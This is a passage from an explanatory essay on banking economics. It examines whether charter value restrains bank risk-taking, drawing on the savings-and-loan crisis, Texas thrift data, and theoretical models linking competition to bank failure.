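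In 1997, Demsetz and colleagues also replaced q with the previous year's accounting return on assets or equity and still found that more profitable banks had less risky assets. They preferred q because safer banks happened to earn more in those years. Gan compared the relationship between charter value and risk at Texas thrifts before and after the real estate collapse, so any bias of the same size in both periods cancels out.

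### Charter values recovered as entry opened up

Furlong and Kwan tracked the market-to-book ratios of publicly traded bank holding companies from 1986 to 2003. By the middle of 1990, more than half of the companies had a ratio below 1, which implies a negative charter value. The median ratio had returned to its mid-1980s level by 1993 and kept rising until 1997. It then fell before rising again, starting in 2000 for small and medium-sized companies. At the end of 2003, virtually every company had a ratio above 1.

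The recovery did not come from weak companies dropping out. The companies that survived until 1993 looked much like the whole group in 1990, and their own ratios rose after that. The recovery also did not come from new barriers to entry, since interstate banking was spreading throughout these years.

Mergers left the country with fewer and larger banks, which could have weakened competition. But the markets for many banking services remained local, and concentration in those markets rose mainly where it had been low. Banks that relied more on core deposits had higher charter values, which suggests that they earned rents by paying depositors less than market rates. This relationship did not strengthen as charter values rose, so Furlong and Kwan doubt that banks gained much market power over depositors.

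They give more weight to better efficiency and a favourable economy and, for the largest companies, to income from fees and other business outside lending. They find no sign that expectations of a government rescue were responsible. Among the very largest companies, bigger ones tended to have lower relative charter values, and this pattern grew stronger over time.

In 1996, Demsetz and colleagues drew a similar distinction between charter value from restrictions that protect every bank in a market and charter value from a bank's own strengths, such as low costs or long relationships with borrowers. They judged that the restrictions had become less important since the 1970s. Opening a market could even raise the charter value of a well-run bank by letting it take customers from badly run rivals.

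A bank's owners should fear losing $10 million of future profits whether the money comes from a local monopoly or from good management. But the source matters to a government deciding whether to limit entry. Well-run banks are likely to have both a high q and few bad loans, so a link between q and safety in the 1990s does not show that protecting banks from competition would make them safer. Among these studies of large banks, only Keeley's finding on branching within states directly links entry rules to charter value.

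Charter value also seems to have restrained risk-taking less as charters regained value. In the 2005 paper, Furlong and Kwan found a strong effect in the earlier years, when charter values were low, and a weaker one later. They point to banks' larger capital and to regulatory changes that made risk more expensive for banks. The threshold in the no-gambling condition could also explain the weaker effect, because once a charter is valuable enough to keep a bank prudent, the bank has no reason to change its behaviour if the charter gains more value.

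The 1997 results of Demsetz and colleagues fit that explanation. Among companies with below-median q, each extra percentage point went with nearly 8 percent less risk, compared with about 2 percent in the full sample. But arithmetic would also make the effect larger at low values of q, because the same loss takes a bigger percentage off the share price.

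## Did lost charter value cause the savings-and-loan failures?

Few of the large bank holding companies in these studies failed, but hundreds of thrifts did. Between 1986 and 1995, regulators closed, sold or rescued 1,043 thrifts, about a third of the number open at the start of 1986 (Curry and Shibut, 2000, *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis*). Lost charter value is one possible cause, but rising interest rates had also wiped out many thrifts' capital, regulators let insolvent thrifts stay open, and some owners deliberately drained money from the thrifts they controlled.

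### Why rising interest rates ruined thrifts

In 1980, about 4,000 federally insured thrifts held $604 billion of assets. They took savings deposits that customers could withdraw at short notice, and lent the money to home buyers for 20 or 30 years at fixed rates. As White explains in *The Savings and Loan Debacle*, this was profitable while interest rates were stable, because long loans earned more than short deposits cost. But if market rates rose sharply, thrifts would have to pay more for deposits while their existing mortgages kept earning the old rates.

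Interest rates began to climb in the mid-1960s, and in 1966 Congress extended the caps on bank deposit rates to thrifts. For about a decade, savers had few other safe places to put small sums, so thrifts could pay them less than the market rate. This made the caps a source of charter value until the late 1970s, when savers began moving to money market funds.

The FDIC's *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking* reports that thrifts made a combined profit of $0.8 billion in 1980, then lost $4.6 billion in 1981 and $4.1 billion in 1982. Their capital, excluding intangible assets, fell from 5.3 percent of total assets to 0.5 percent. By the end of 1982, 415 thrifts with almost a third of the industry's assets were insolvent.

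Even these figures overstated the industry's health, because thrifts kept old mortgages on their books at face value. The economist Edward Kane estimated that the true net worth of thrifts and savings banks in December 1981 was between minus $100 billion and minus $175 billion. Pyle, a Berkeley finance professor, cited this estimate in a 1984 article on deposit insurance.

Losing capital affects the owners' incentives in the same way as losing charter value. Suppose the example bank, with $94 million of deposits and a $10 million charter, is a thrift whose $100 million of assets are all 8 percent mortgages. In an illustration in the FDIC's history, high interest rates cut the value of such a mortgage by a fifth. That would leave the thrift with $80 million of assets, $14 million less than its deposits. The charter is worth too little to cover the shortfall, so the owners have nothing left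 to lose, even though no new competitor has entered their town.

### Regulators let insolvent thrifts grow

A national commission later estimated that closing the insolvent thrifts in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion. Their insurer, the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC), had $6.3 billion. Many officials also thought the losses existed only on paper and would vanish when interest rates fell.

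The thrifts' federal regulator, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, therefore chose forbearance. It cut the capital requirement from 5 percent of insured deposits to 3 percent by January 1982 and relaxed its accounting rules, so that many insolvent thrifts appeared sound. Interest rates did fall, and many traditional thrifts became profitable again in 1983. But thrifts with no tangible capital still controlled 35 percent of the industry's assets.

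Congress meanwhile gave thrifts more ways to invest. The Garn-St Germain Act of 1982 let them make more commercial loans and removed the limit on the size of a loan relative to the value of the property, so a thrift could lend a developer the whole appraised value of a project. Some states went further, and from January 1983 California let the thrifts it chartered invest in property without limit.

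White, a former member of the Bank Board, considers the wider powers sensible, because thrifts needed to depend less on fixed-rate mortgages. In White's account, the mistake was weakening supervision just when thrifts with little capital had strong reasons to gamble.

It also became easier to own a thrift. Until 1982, a federally chartered thrift that issued stock needed at least 400 shareholders, and none could hold more than 10 percent of the shares. The Bank Board then dropped both requirements. New thrifts had 20 years to build up to the full capital requirement, so $2 million from the founders could support $1.3 billion of assets by the end of the first year. Regulators had granted charters based on whether a community needed another thrift, but under the Reagan administration they approved any applicant with competent managers and a sound business plan.

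Thrifts' assets grew by 56 percent from the end of 1982 to the end of 1985, more than twice as fast as those of commercial banks. Much of the money came through brokers, who collected savings from across the country and placed them, in insured amounts, with whichever thrifts paid the highest interest rates. Mortgages fell from 78 percent of thrifts' assets in 1981 to 56 percent in 1986. Thrifts bought stakes in casinos, ski resorts and windmill farms, but the FDIC thinks risky loans to property developers were probably the main cause of failures after 1982.

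Texas thrifts more than doubled their assets in three years. One of them, Empire Savings and Loan, grew from about $13 million to over $300 million between 1981 and 1983 and failed in March 1984. Supervision weakened at the same time. The Bank Board moved its regional office from Little Rock to Dallas in 1983, and examinations in the district fell by a third. Oil prices collapsed in 1986, and Congress withdrew tax breaks for commercial property the same year. By the end of 1987, Texas accounted for 62 percent of the losses at unprofitable thrifts nationwide.

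FSLIC was insolvent by the end of 1986, but Congress did not commit taxpayers' money to the clean-up until 1989. The FDIC's history puts the final cost at about $160 billion. Curry and Shibut later counted $152.9 billion, of which taxpayers paid $123.8 billion.

The difference between $25 billion and these totals overstates the cost of waiting, since some of the thrifts that failed later were solvent in 1982. Mutual savings banks, which had suffered similar losses on fixed-rate loans, are a better guide. The FDIC insured them, and it had the money to close failing banks and kept tight control over the others. Some of those banks later failed too, but at a small fraction of the cost of the thrift failures. The comparison is imperfect because savings banks were concentrated in the Northeast, far from the oil states.

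Forbearance can also make a charter look valuable. *FSLIC Forbearances to Stockholders and the Value of Savings and Loan Shares* (Thomson 1987) gives the example of Beverly Hills Savings and Loan. At the end of March 1985, about a month before regulators took it over, its liabilities exceeded its tangible assets by $58 million, yet its shares were worth $19 million. Thomson concludes that investors were paying for the chance that regulators would let the thrift stay open and recover. A deeply insolvent thrift needs a large gain to recover, so shareholders do not protect this kind of value by avoiding risk.

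### Did Texas thrifts with fewer rivals behave differently?

Gan used the property collapse to test whether local competition had made thrifts more willing to gamble. The data covered 259 Texas thrifts, 187 in urban areas and 72 in rural ones. Because mortgage lending was local, the number of thrifts in a town was a reasonable measure of the competition each one faced.

The collapse came from outside the industry. Office buildings in the Southwest lost 30 percent of their value between 1985 and 1987, and Houston house prices fell by about as much. The average Texas thrift earned 0.22 percent of its assets in 1984 and lost 0.22 percent in 1986. With current profits gone, thrifts should have moved to either very high or very low risk, depending on their prospects.

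Only five of the thrifts had publicly traded shares, so Gan could not have used q even without its other defects. Gan instead estimated charter value from profits before the collapse. Gan first predicted each thrift's 1984 return on assets from the number of thrifts in its town, its past profits and other features of the thrift and the town, then tested whether thrifts with lower predicted profits took more risk when the market fell.

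In the first stage, thrifts with more local rivals earned less. The urban estimate implies that a thrift with one rival earned about 0.7 percentage points less on its assets than a thrift with none. That is large for an industry with average profits of 0.22 percent, but profits varied widely, and all the variables together explained only 6 percent of the variation among urban thrifts. The rural estimate was also negative but not statistically significant. Most rural thrifts were the only thrift in town, which left little variation to study.

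Gan measured risk by thrifts' direct investments in property and their use of brokered deposits. Direct investments were ownership stakes rather than loans. They were small, but they usually came with much larger development loans. For example, a thrift might put $1,000 into a joint venture with a developer and then lend the venture the money to build. Thrifts paid high rates for brokered deposits and used them to grow quickly.

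| Average share of assets | 1984 | 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct property investment, Texas | 0.96% | 2.28% |
| Direct property investment, other states | 0.24% | 0.33% |
| Brokered deposits, Texas | 3.96% | 7.68% |
| Brokered deposits, other states | 1.40% | 1.14% |

Texas thrifts also began to differ more in their use of brokered deposits. The gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles doubled, from about 12 percent of assets to 24 percent, but did not change in the rest of the country. The gap could have widened because thrifts moved to opposite extremes, or because some took more risk while the rest stayed the same.

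Gan scored each thrift 0 if it reduced its risk between 1984 and 1987, 1 if it increased it and 2 if it failed. Urban thrifts with lower predicted profits had higher scores. When risk was measured by direct property investment, a predicted return on assets one percentage point lower was associated with a score about 0.24 higher. The relationship for brokered deposits was in the same direction but weaker, and was statistically significant at the usual levels only when Gan added further controls or looked at surviving thrifts alone. Gan found no effect among rural thrifts, probably because developers had overbuilt mainly in the cities.

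In the last test, Gan followed the urban thrifts from 1984 to 1989 and compared each with itself in other years. In 1986 and 1987, a thrift whose predicted return was one percentage point lower added an extra 0.6 percent or so of its assets in direct property investment. Combined with the first stage, this implies that a thrift with three local rivals would have added nearly 1 percent of its assets more than a thrift with none. The average urban thrift added 1.8 percent, so the effect is substantial, though both estimates are imprecise. The relationship was again negative for brokered deposits, but significant only after Gan controlled for how much capital the thrifts had.

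The design avoids some of the problems with q, but it still assumes that the number of thrifts in a town affected risk only through profits. Gan reports that population density almost entirely determined how many thrifts a town had, and dense towns may also have had bigger property booms and busts. If so, thrifts there would have had more chances to invest in property and larger losses to recover, whatever their charters were worth. Comparing each thrift with itself over time does not solve this, because the collapse may have hit dense towns harder.

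Gan's data also give little support to the idea that low charter value caused the failures themselves. The 26 thrifts that failed by 1987 had about the same predicted profits as those that survived. Gan suggests that forbearance hid the connection, since regulators might have left open a thrift that had gambled and lost. Many more Texas thrifts disappeared in 1988 and 1989, but by then the Bank Board was merging sick thrifts with healthy ones, so Gan ends the comparison of survivors and failures before 1988. The study's evidence is about which thrifts took risks in a crisis, and in ordinary years Gan found no significant link between predicted profits and risk.

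### Owners who planned to fail

Owners who gamble on risky loans want those loans to be repaid, but the owners of many failed thrifts seem not to have cared. In *Looting*, Akerlof and Romer (1993) point out that these thrifts kept poor records of their loans, did not check what borrowers told them and sometimes did not ask for an application form. A lender hoping to be repaid would not behave like this. They argue that the owners were looting the thrifts by paying themselves as much as possible and leaving the debts to the insurer.

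In their model, owners compare what the thrift is worth with the most they can take out of it before it fails. Suppose the accounting rules let them take $5 million. If the thrift's capital and charter are worth $16 million, the owners do better by running it properly. If they are worth only $3 million, the owners take the $5 million and let the thrift fail. The owners then have no reason to care how much the insurer loses, and may make $100 million of bad loans to generate $5 million in fees.

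Construction lending made this easy. The FDIC gives the example of a developer who asks for $1 million for two years at 12 percent interest with a 4 percent fee. The thrift could lend $1.28 million instead and pay itself the $240,000 of interest and the $40,000 fee out of the loan. The borrower could not miss a payment for two years, even if the project was worthless, and the thrift could meanwhile report a profit and pay dividends.

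Mergers were another method. In an example from Akerlof and Romer, a thrift takes over an insolvent one for nothing, and the deal reduces the buyer's real income by $80 million a year. Accounting rules let the buyer count the gap between the market value and the face value of the acquired mortgages as income over seven years, but spread the matching cost over forty years. It could report $123 million a year of artificial income, enough to cover the real loss and pay its owners an extra $43 million a year.

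Akerlof and Romer support their argument mainly with individual cases. At Empire, for instance, developers and thrift owners sold land back and forth at ever higher prices so that the thrift could lend more against it. Such cases show that looting happened and could have been expensive, but not how much of the total cost it explains. According to the FDIC's history, most thrifts were free of fraud. Gan's measures can't distinguish looting from gambling, because looters and gamblers would both want brokered deposits and stakes in new developments.

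Looting is consistent with the charter value hypothesis. Owners have less reason to loot a valuable thrift, and Akerlof and Romer write that the end of the caps on deposit rates removed the last of the charter value that had discouraged looting. But regulators can also prevent looting without protecting thrifts' profits, by requiring honest accounting and restricting dividends to limit what owners can take out.

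### Shareholders and depositors as owners

In 1980, four-fifths of federally insured thrifts were mutuals, which belong to their depositors, and the rest were stock thrifts, which belong to shareholders. Depositors in a mutual mostly receive a fixed rate of interest, so unlike shareholders, they gain little when a risky investment pays off.

In *Organizational form and risk taking in the savings and loan industry*, Esty (1997) found that profits varied more at stock thrifts than at mutuals between 1982 and 1988, and that mutuals bought riskier assets after converting to stock ownership. In *A case study of organizational form and risk shifting*, also from 1997, Esty followed two thrifts that were similar until 1983. One of them converted and only then adopted a riskier strategy. It made large payments to its controlling shareholders before it failed.

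Some thrifts may have converted to stock ownership because they wanted to take more risk, so ownership may not have caused all of the change. But the difference between mutual and stock thrifts has lasted. *Organizational Form and Thrift Risk During the US Housing Boom and Bust* (Balla, Prescott and Rosenberger, 2025) found that mutuals increased their risk less than stock thrifts from 2001 to 2006 and failed at a much lower rate from 2007 to 2013, after controlling for local economic conditions.

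Stock thrifts held 64 percent of the industry's assets by 1986. Stock and mutual thrifts faced the same interest rates and deregulation, so lost charter value cannot by itself explain why stock thrifts took more risk. It may have mattered most where the owners stood to gain from taking risks.

A later change affected what thrift owners could lose without affecting competition. During the 1980s, FSLIC often gave failed thrifts money to stay open. The agency that took over its work in 1989 could at first only close or sell them. Sharma (2022), in *Government Assistance and Moral Hazard*, found that stock thrifts then moved into safer assets relative to mutuals. Sharma estimated that if assistance had continued, stock thrifts would have held $4.5 billion less in securities and made $2.14 billion more in loans.

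This fits the charter value hypothesis, but Congress also raised capital requirements in 1989, which may explain part of the result. Comparing stock thrifts with mutuals removes the effect of those requirements only if they affected both kinds equally. Stock thrifts' construction lending rose slightly, contrary to the general pattern.

### Where the competition came from

A limit on new charters can protect only profits that new thrifts would otherwise take. It could not have protected the value of thrifts' old mortgages from rising interest rates. It also could not have preserved the rents from capped deposit rates, which thrifts lost because savers could earn more elsewhere. To keep those rents, Congress would also have had to restrict money market funds, leaving small savers with less than the market rate while inflation was high.

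The FDIC's figures also show that most of the new thrifts arrived too late to have caused the first insolvencies.

| Year | New thrifts chartered | Insolvent thrifts at year-end |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 68 | 43 |
| 1981 | 25 | 112 |
| 1982 | 26 | 415 |
| 1983 | 47 | 515 |
| 1984 | 133 | 695 |
| 1985 | 88 | 705 |
| 1986 | 27 | 672 |

Mergers and closures outnumbered the new charters, so the total number of insured thrifts fell from 3,993 in 1980 to 3,136 in 1984. The number of new charters is therefore not evidence that local markets were becoming more crowded with thrifts. Competition could still have grown, because brokers let a thrift in one state bid for savings in all the others.

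New thrifts may have done more damage through their own lending than by reducing the charter value of older ones. Curry and Shibut list excessive chartering among the causes of the crisis, and Gan found that Texas thrifts founded between 1984 and 1987 took significantly more risk on average than the others. A stricter limit on entry would have kept out some of these new thrifts, but so would a rule requiring founders to put up more than $2 million to run a billion-dollar thrift.

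Barriers to entry also helped the insurers cover part of their losses. In the early 1980s, out-of-state companies bought more than a dozen troubled institutions and, as Pyle observes, paid extra because the purchase let them into a state otherwise closed to them. The insurers lost this source of money as the barriers fell. The money ultimately came from customers in the protected markets, who would have gained from more competition.

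In Texas, some of the most damaging competition came from thrifts that were already insolvent. They needed cash to stay open, and deposit insurance let them attract it by offering high rates. Even well-capitalised Texas banks and thrifts had to pay an estimated half a percentage point or more above the national rate to keep their depositors. On the example bank's $94 million of deposits, that would cost $470,000 a year, almost half the yearly rent that made its charter worth $10 million. Forbearance therefore reduced the charter value of sound institutions too. The premium peaked in mid-1987, and by the end of 1989 Texas banks were paying only 0.08 percentage points more than banks elsewhere. Regulators had lowered the premium by replacing the insolvent thrifts' most expensive deposits and merging some of the thrifts that paid the highest rates.

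## Can less competition make banks riskier?

Banks compete for borrowers as well as depositors, and a bank with few rivals can charge more for its loans. Under the charter value hypothesis, the higher rates give the bank extra profit to protect. But they may also lead borrowers to take more risk.

Boyd and de Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, argued that this could reverse the hypothesis, so that banks become riskier as their markets become more concentrated. An earlier version of the article, *Bank Risk-Taking and Competition Revisited* (De Nicolo and Boyd, 2003), objected that the older theory had led regulators to encourage mergers when banks were unstable. If Boyd and de Nicoló were right, those mergers may have made banks riskier.

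### Expensive loans and riskier borrowers

In Boyd and de Nicoló's model, borrowers decide how risky their projects are, and the bank can't see what they choose. Boyd, De Nicolò and Jalal (2007), in *Bank Competition, Risk, and Asset Allocations*, set out the borrower's problem. A borrower with no money of its own borrows a dollar and picks a project that pays S dollars if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Projects with a higher payoff succeed less often, so the probability of success, p(S), falls as S rises. If the borrower has to repay R, it chooses S to maximise

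p(S)(S − R).

At the best choice,

p(S) = −p′(S)(S − R),

where p′(S), a negative number, is the rate at which the probability of success changes as S rises. The left side is the expected gain from aiming for one more dollar. The right side is the expected loss from succeeding less often. A higher R reduces S − R, the profit that the borrower would lose by failing, so the borrower picks a riskier project.

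This is the same reasoning as in the no-gambling condition, but applied to the borrower instead of the bank. *Financial Intermediation, Competition, and Risk* (De Nicolò and Lucchetta, 2009) therefore describes the model as applying the charter value hypothesis to both firms and banks.

Suppose a firm borrows $100 and can choose between two projects. The safe one pays $120 and succeeds 99 percent of the time, while the risky one pays $121 and succeeds 90 percent of the time. If the firm owes the bank $106, it makes an average profit of $13.86 on the safe project and $13.50 on the risky one, so it chooses the safe one. If it owes $112, the averages are $7.92 and $8.10, so it chooses the risky one. The switch happens once the firm owes more than $110.

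The bank may charge 12 percent even if it foresees that the firm will then gamble. Suppose it funds a $100 loan entirely with insured deposits that cost 5 percent. If it charges 10 percent, the most it can ask without making the firm gamble, it earns an average of 0.99 × $5, or $4.95. If it charges 12 percent, it earns an average of 0.90 × $7, or $6.30, and the deposit insurer bears the losses when the firm fails.

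When there are more banks, they lend more in total, which pushes loan rates down. They also bid up deposit rates, so each bank's margin shrinks and its charter loses value. But in this model, a bank can't respond by moving into riskier assets. Its borrowers choose safer projects because their loans cost less, which makes the bank safer too.

Boyd and colleagues then let banks in their model hold government bonds as well as loans. Once there are enough banks, adding more still reduces the risk of failure. But when there are very few, they can stop lending altogether and hold only bonds, which means they cannot fail. This happens because the loan rates they would charge would make borrowers so risky that lending would endanger the banks' profits from cheap deposits.

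A more serious objection is that real banks choose whom to lend to. If cheaper loans make every borrower somewhat safer, a bank can offset this by lending to a property developer instead of a shopkeeper. A thinner margin also gives it more reason to do so, because it has less to lose if the loan goes bad. Freixas and Ma (2014), in *Banking Competition and Stability*, note that when a model includes both the bank's choice and the borrower's, competition can again increase risk overall, as the charter value hypothesis predicts. Boyd and de Nicoló's result is therefore most persuasive where banks have little control over the risk of their loans.

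Higher deposit rates may also bring more money into banks. In De Nicolò and Lucchetta's model, people decide whether to become bankers or depositors, and more of them become depositors when deposit rates rise. The remaining banks earn less per dollar but have more dollars to lend. If a bank's margin falls from $3 to $2 per $100 while its deposits double from $100 million to $200 million, its yearly profit rises from $3 million to $4 million. It then has more to lose by failing, so it takes less risk.

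*Welfare and bank risk-taking* (Lucchetta, 2024) uses a similar approach but finds that competitive banks fail more often than monopolists. In the 2009 model, making loans safer takes the same effort however much the bank lends, so a larger bank has more reason to be careful. In the 2024 model, the effort grows in proportion to lending, so only the margin per dollar lent matters. The later assumption seems more realistic, since checking twice as many loans takes roughly twice as many loan officers.

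Lucchetta still concludes that competition is best for society. Competition moves resources out of running banks and into productive investment, and in the model the extra output outweighs the losses from additional failures. A higher failure rate alone therefore doesn't justify protecting banks from competition.

### Interest from the borrowers who repay

Boyd and de Nicoló assume that a bank's loans all succeed or all fail together, so interest on good loans never helps cover losses on bad ones. Martinez-Miera and Repullo dropped this assumption in *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?* (2008; final version 2010). In their model, whether a loan defaults depends partly on the state of the economy, which affects all borrowers, and partly on the borrower's own luck. Some borrowers repay even in a bad year, and the higher the loan rate, the more defaults their interest can cover.

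A simple version has a bank with no capital that charges a loan rate r and pays depositors d. It loses its interest and a fraction λ of the principal on each loan that defaults. If a share x of its loans default, it survives as long as

(1 − x)r − λx ≥ d, or x ≤ (r − d)/(r + λ).

The right side of the second inequality is the bank's cushion, the largest share of its loans that can default without the bank failing. A higher loan rate increases the cushion but also makes borrowers more likely to default. Suppose deposits cost 5 percent and the bank loses half the principal on a defaulted loan. Suppose also that borrowers differ in how readily they turn to risky projects, so that defaults rise slowly with the loan rate at first and then faster.

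| Banks in the market | Loan rate | Defaults in an average year | Most defaults the bank can survive | Cushion as a multiple of average defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 12% | 6.0% | 11.3% | 1.9 |
| A few | 10% | 2.5% | 8.3% | 3.3 |
| Several | 8% | 1.3% | 5.2% | 4.0 |
| Many | 6% | 1.0% | 1.8% | 1.8 |

A recession that doubled the usual number of defaults would ruin the monopolist and the bank with many rivals, but a bank with some rivals, though not many, would survive. As the number of banks increases, the risk of failure first falls and then rises, forming a U-shaped curve.

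When the monopolist gets its first few rivals, average defaults fall by more than half and the cushion shrinks by only about a quarter, so the borrowers' response matters more, as Boyd and de Nicoló argued. When a market goes from several banks to many, defaults fall by less than a quarter but the cushion shrinks by almost two-thirds, so the loss of interest income matters more. As competition drives the margin towards zero, a bank without capital loses its entire cushion, however safe its borrowers become.

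The left side of the U depends on how strongly borrowers respond to loan rates. If 1 percent of loans defaulted at every rate in the table, the monopolist would be the safest of the four banks and each new rival would add to the risk. Judging whether more competition would make a particular market safer therefore requires evidence about borrowers as well as a count of banks. In the United States in the 1970s, a new bank could have had opposite effects on risk in a town with one bank and a city with many.

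### Careful banks that fail more often

A bank that controls its own risk may also become more careful when it faces more competition. *Does Competition Make Banks More Risk-Seeking?* (Arping 2014), the working paper behind the 2019 article, models a bank that competes for deposits and decides how closely to monitor its loans. Monitoring includes checking borrowers before lending and following them afterwards.

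If the bank gains market power, it can pay depositors less. This makes its charter more valuable and lets its owners keep more of the benefit from good monitoring, which both encourage care. But the bank is also already less likely to fail, so monitoring does less to improve its chance of survival, and it may monitor less.

Suppose that good monitoring costs a bank $300,000 a year and halves its probability of failure. A sheltered bank has a charter worth $20 million and, without monitoring, a 2 percent chance of failing each year. Monitoring would cut that chance to 1 percent, saving the owners an average of 1 percent of $20 million, or $200,000, a year. That is less than monitoring costs, so they don't do it.

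Competition then halves the value of the charter. It also narrows the bank's margin, which raises the probability of failure to 8 percent without monitoring or 4 percent with it. Monitoring now saves the owners an expected 4 percent of $10 million, or $400,000, so they pay for it. The bank is more careful, but its yearly probability of failure doubles from 2 percent to 4 percent.

If the charter's value had fallen to $5 million instead, monitoring would have saved only $200,000, so the bank would have stayed careless and failed with a probability of 8 percent. Competition can therefore make a bank more careful or less careful. Arping finds that banks with little debt relative to their capital take less risk when they face competition, while weaker banks may take more.

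In Arping's model, more competition for deposits always makes bank failures more common if capital stays the same. A bank sheltered from competition becomes less careful only because cheap deposits have made it safer, and it would have no reason to do so if that left it more likely to fail than before. Capital adds to the effect, because owners of very profitable banks choose to hold more of it to protect their charters, while owners of banks in competitive markets hold as little as the rules allow. But the model leaves out how borrowers respond to loan rates, so the result does not rule out Boyd and de Nicoló's effect in the loan market.

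Risk-taking differs from the risk of failure. Risk-taking is what a bank chooses to do, such as lending to speculative developers or skimping on checks, while the risk of failure also depends on the profits and capital available to absorb losses. Arping shows that competition can move the two in opposite directions, so a supervisor who sees safer loans might wrongly conclude that the banks are safer too.

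The same distinction applies to the earlier evidence. Gan's data on property investments and brokered deposits at Texas thrifts are about risk-taking, while the interest rates on large certificates of deposit in Keeley's study reflect the risk of failure, whatever its cause.

A bank's own borrowing can also keep safer loans from making it safer. Freixas and Ma point out that a bank with safer loans may decide to hold less capital and borrow more. If it aims for a fixed probability of insolvency, the extra borrowing cancels the whole benefit of the safer loans. They also distinguish insolvency from illiquidity, in which a bank with sound loans fails because its lenders withdraw their money and it has to sell assets cheaply. Thinner profits make illiquidity more likely if the bank's borrowing stays the same.

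### Expected rescues and comfortable managers

Concentrated markets often have very large banks, which governments are reluctant to let fail. *Too Big to Fail*, a paper from the Levy Economics Institute, argues that rescues encourage large banks to take excessive risk and lead other banks to grow until they too are protected. Officials have promised "never again" during crises, then approved more large mergers once the economy recovered.

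How much this weakens the effect of charter value depends on whom the government rescues. If shareholders expect to keep their bank, a rescue weakens the threat of closure just as forbearance does. Suppose a merger doubles the value of a bank's charter from $10 million to $20 million, but also makes the bank so large that its owners expect to keep the charter in six failures out of ten. A failure would then cost them $8 million of charter value on average, compared with $10 million before the merger. If the government protects only the bank's creditors, the shareholders still lose everything. But the creditors, like insured depositors, then have little reason to charge a risky bank more.

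Before the financial crisis of 2007–09, the economist Mishkin reviewed a book on the subject by Gary Stern and Ron Feldman. He thought they had overstated the problem and given too little credit to a 1991 law that improved bank supervision. The rescues of large banks during the crisis make Stern and Feldman's concern look more justified.

But this argument applies to large banks, and limits on entry often kept US banks small. The only bank in a small town could have great power over its customers without being important enough to rescue. When states removed their barriers to branching and interstate banking, they opened these local monopolies to competition but also allowed banks to merge into much larger companies, which could strengthen expectations of a rescue.

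Protected profits may also never reach the owners. A manager whose bank has no rivals can hire too many staff, tolerate weak controls and still report a profit. If the example bank's managers let costs rise by $700,000 a year, only $300,000 of its $1 million rent is left for the owners. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the charter is worth $3 million to them instead of $10 million. The owners then have much less reason to avoid failure, even though customers pay just as much for the protection.

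De Nicolò's *Bank Risk-Taking and Bank Rents* (2025) found that, in a large sample of US bank holding companies from 1995 to 2023, companies with larger rents, whether from pricing power or government guarantees, tended to have higher operating costs. Some of that money may have paid for better service or more careful lending, so high costs do not prove that managers were wasteful.

Slack also doesn't necessarily lead to more risk, since managers may turn down a gamble that would endanger a comfortable job. Economists call this preference for avoiding effort and trouble the "quiet life". It could lead to high costs and safe loans, or to loans that nobody checks properly, and we can't tell which from operating costs alone.

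### What evidence could tell the theories apart?

Researchers have to examine both bad loans and bank failures to tell the main theories apart, because the theories differ in what they predict about the two together.

| Theory | Effect of more competition on loan risk | Effect of more competition on bank failures |
|---|---|---|
| Charter value hypothesis | Increases | Increase |
| Boyd and de Nicoló | Decreases | Decrease |
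| Martinez-Miera and Repullo | Decreases | Can decrease at first, then increase |
| Arping | Increases or decreases | Increase |

If loans became safer while bank failures rose, for example, the simple charter value hypothesis and Boyd and de Nicoló's theory would both be wrong about that market, but Martinez-Miera and Repullo's theory and Arping's could still be right. To choose between these two, researchers would need to know whether cheaper loans had led borrowers to change their projects or the bank had begun to monitor borrowers more closely.

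Records of individual loans would help test Boyd and de Nicoló's theory. The test needs similar borrowers who pay different rates because their local banks face different amounts of competition. Without such a comparison, a link between high loan rates and defaults proves little, because banks charge risky borrowers more to begin with. The records should also show who received the loans. If existing borrowers default less often after their rates fall, that supports Boyd and de Nicoló, but if the bank also starts lending to riskier customers, it has become more willing to take risks itself.

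Boyd and colleagues predict that, once there are more than a certain number of banks, competition leads banks to put more of their money into loans and less into bonds, and they report this pattern in US and international data. Under the charter value hypothesis, this shift would look like extra risk-taking, but in their model the risk of failure can fall at the same time.

Researchers could study the effect of rescues by checking whether large banks borrow more cheaply than small banks with similar assets, and whether the shareholders of rescued banks kept their stakes. A study that counts only closures would make rescued banks look safe. To study managerial slack, it would help to know whether operating costs fall and whether loan checks improve or worsen when rivals arrive.

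In *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?*, Jiang, Levine and Lin (2017) examined several such channels together, including bank profits, charter values and relationship lending, in which a bank relies on its long experience with a borrower. This kind of evidence is more informative than an overall link between competition and risk because it can show which part of a theory has failed.

Many studies measure competition by concentration, the share of a market held by its largest banks, but a concentrated market can be competitive if new banks can enter easily. In *Bank Concentration and Fragility* (2005), Beck, Demirguc-Kunt and Levine concluded that concentration probably measured something other than a lack of competition. They suggest that banks in concentrated systems may be safer partly because they are larger and better diversified.

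Banks' troubles can also cause concentration. In 2001, the British authorities stopped Lloyds TSB from taking over Abbey, another bank. In 2008, they let it take over HBOS, a struggling rival, despite opposition from the Office of Fair Trading. The crisis made the British market more concentrated, so a simple comparison could make it look as if concentration had caused the distress that led to the merger. A better test would use a change in competition unrelated to the banks' health.

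## What happened where entry rules differed for reasons unrelated to risk?

Bankers prefer to open banks where business is growing. Suppose a railway reaches a small town, land prices rise, two new banks open and merchants borrow heavily to expand. If banks fail when the boom ends, competition will appear to have caused the failures, even though the boom led to both. In another town, steady growth might attract new banks and also help borrowers repay, so competition would appear to make banks safer.

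The ideal test would vary barriers to entry at random across otherwise identical markets, according to Liberty Street Economics' *Once Upon a Time in the Banking Sector* (2019). Nobody can run that experiment, but a law sometimes has a similar effect by accident. Economists call this a natural experiment.

### Towns on either side of 6,000 people

Carlson, Correia and Luck (2022), in *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability*, found entry rules that differed for reasons unrelated to risk in the National Banking Era, which ran from the Civil War to the founding of the Federal Reserve in 1913. The founders of a federally chartered bank had to put up at least $50,000 of capital in a town of up to 6,000 people, and $100,000 in a larger town of up to 50,000. Because the requirement was a fixed sum rather than a ratio to assets, it made banks harder to open but did not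 limit how much they could borrow afterwards. More than two-thirds of new banks opened with exactly the minimum.

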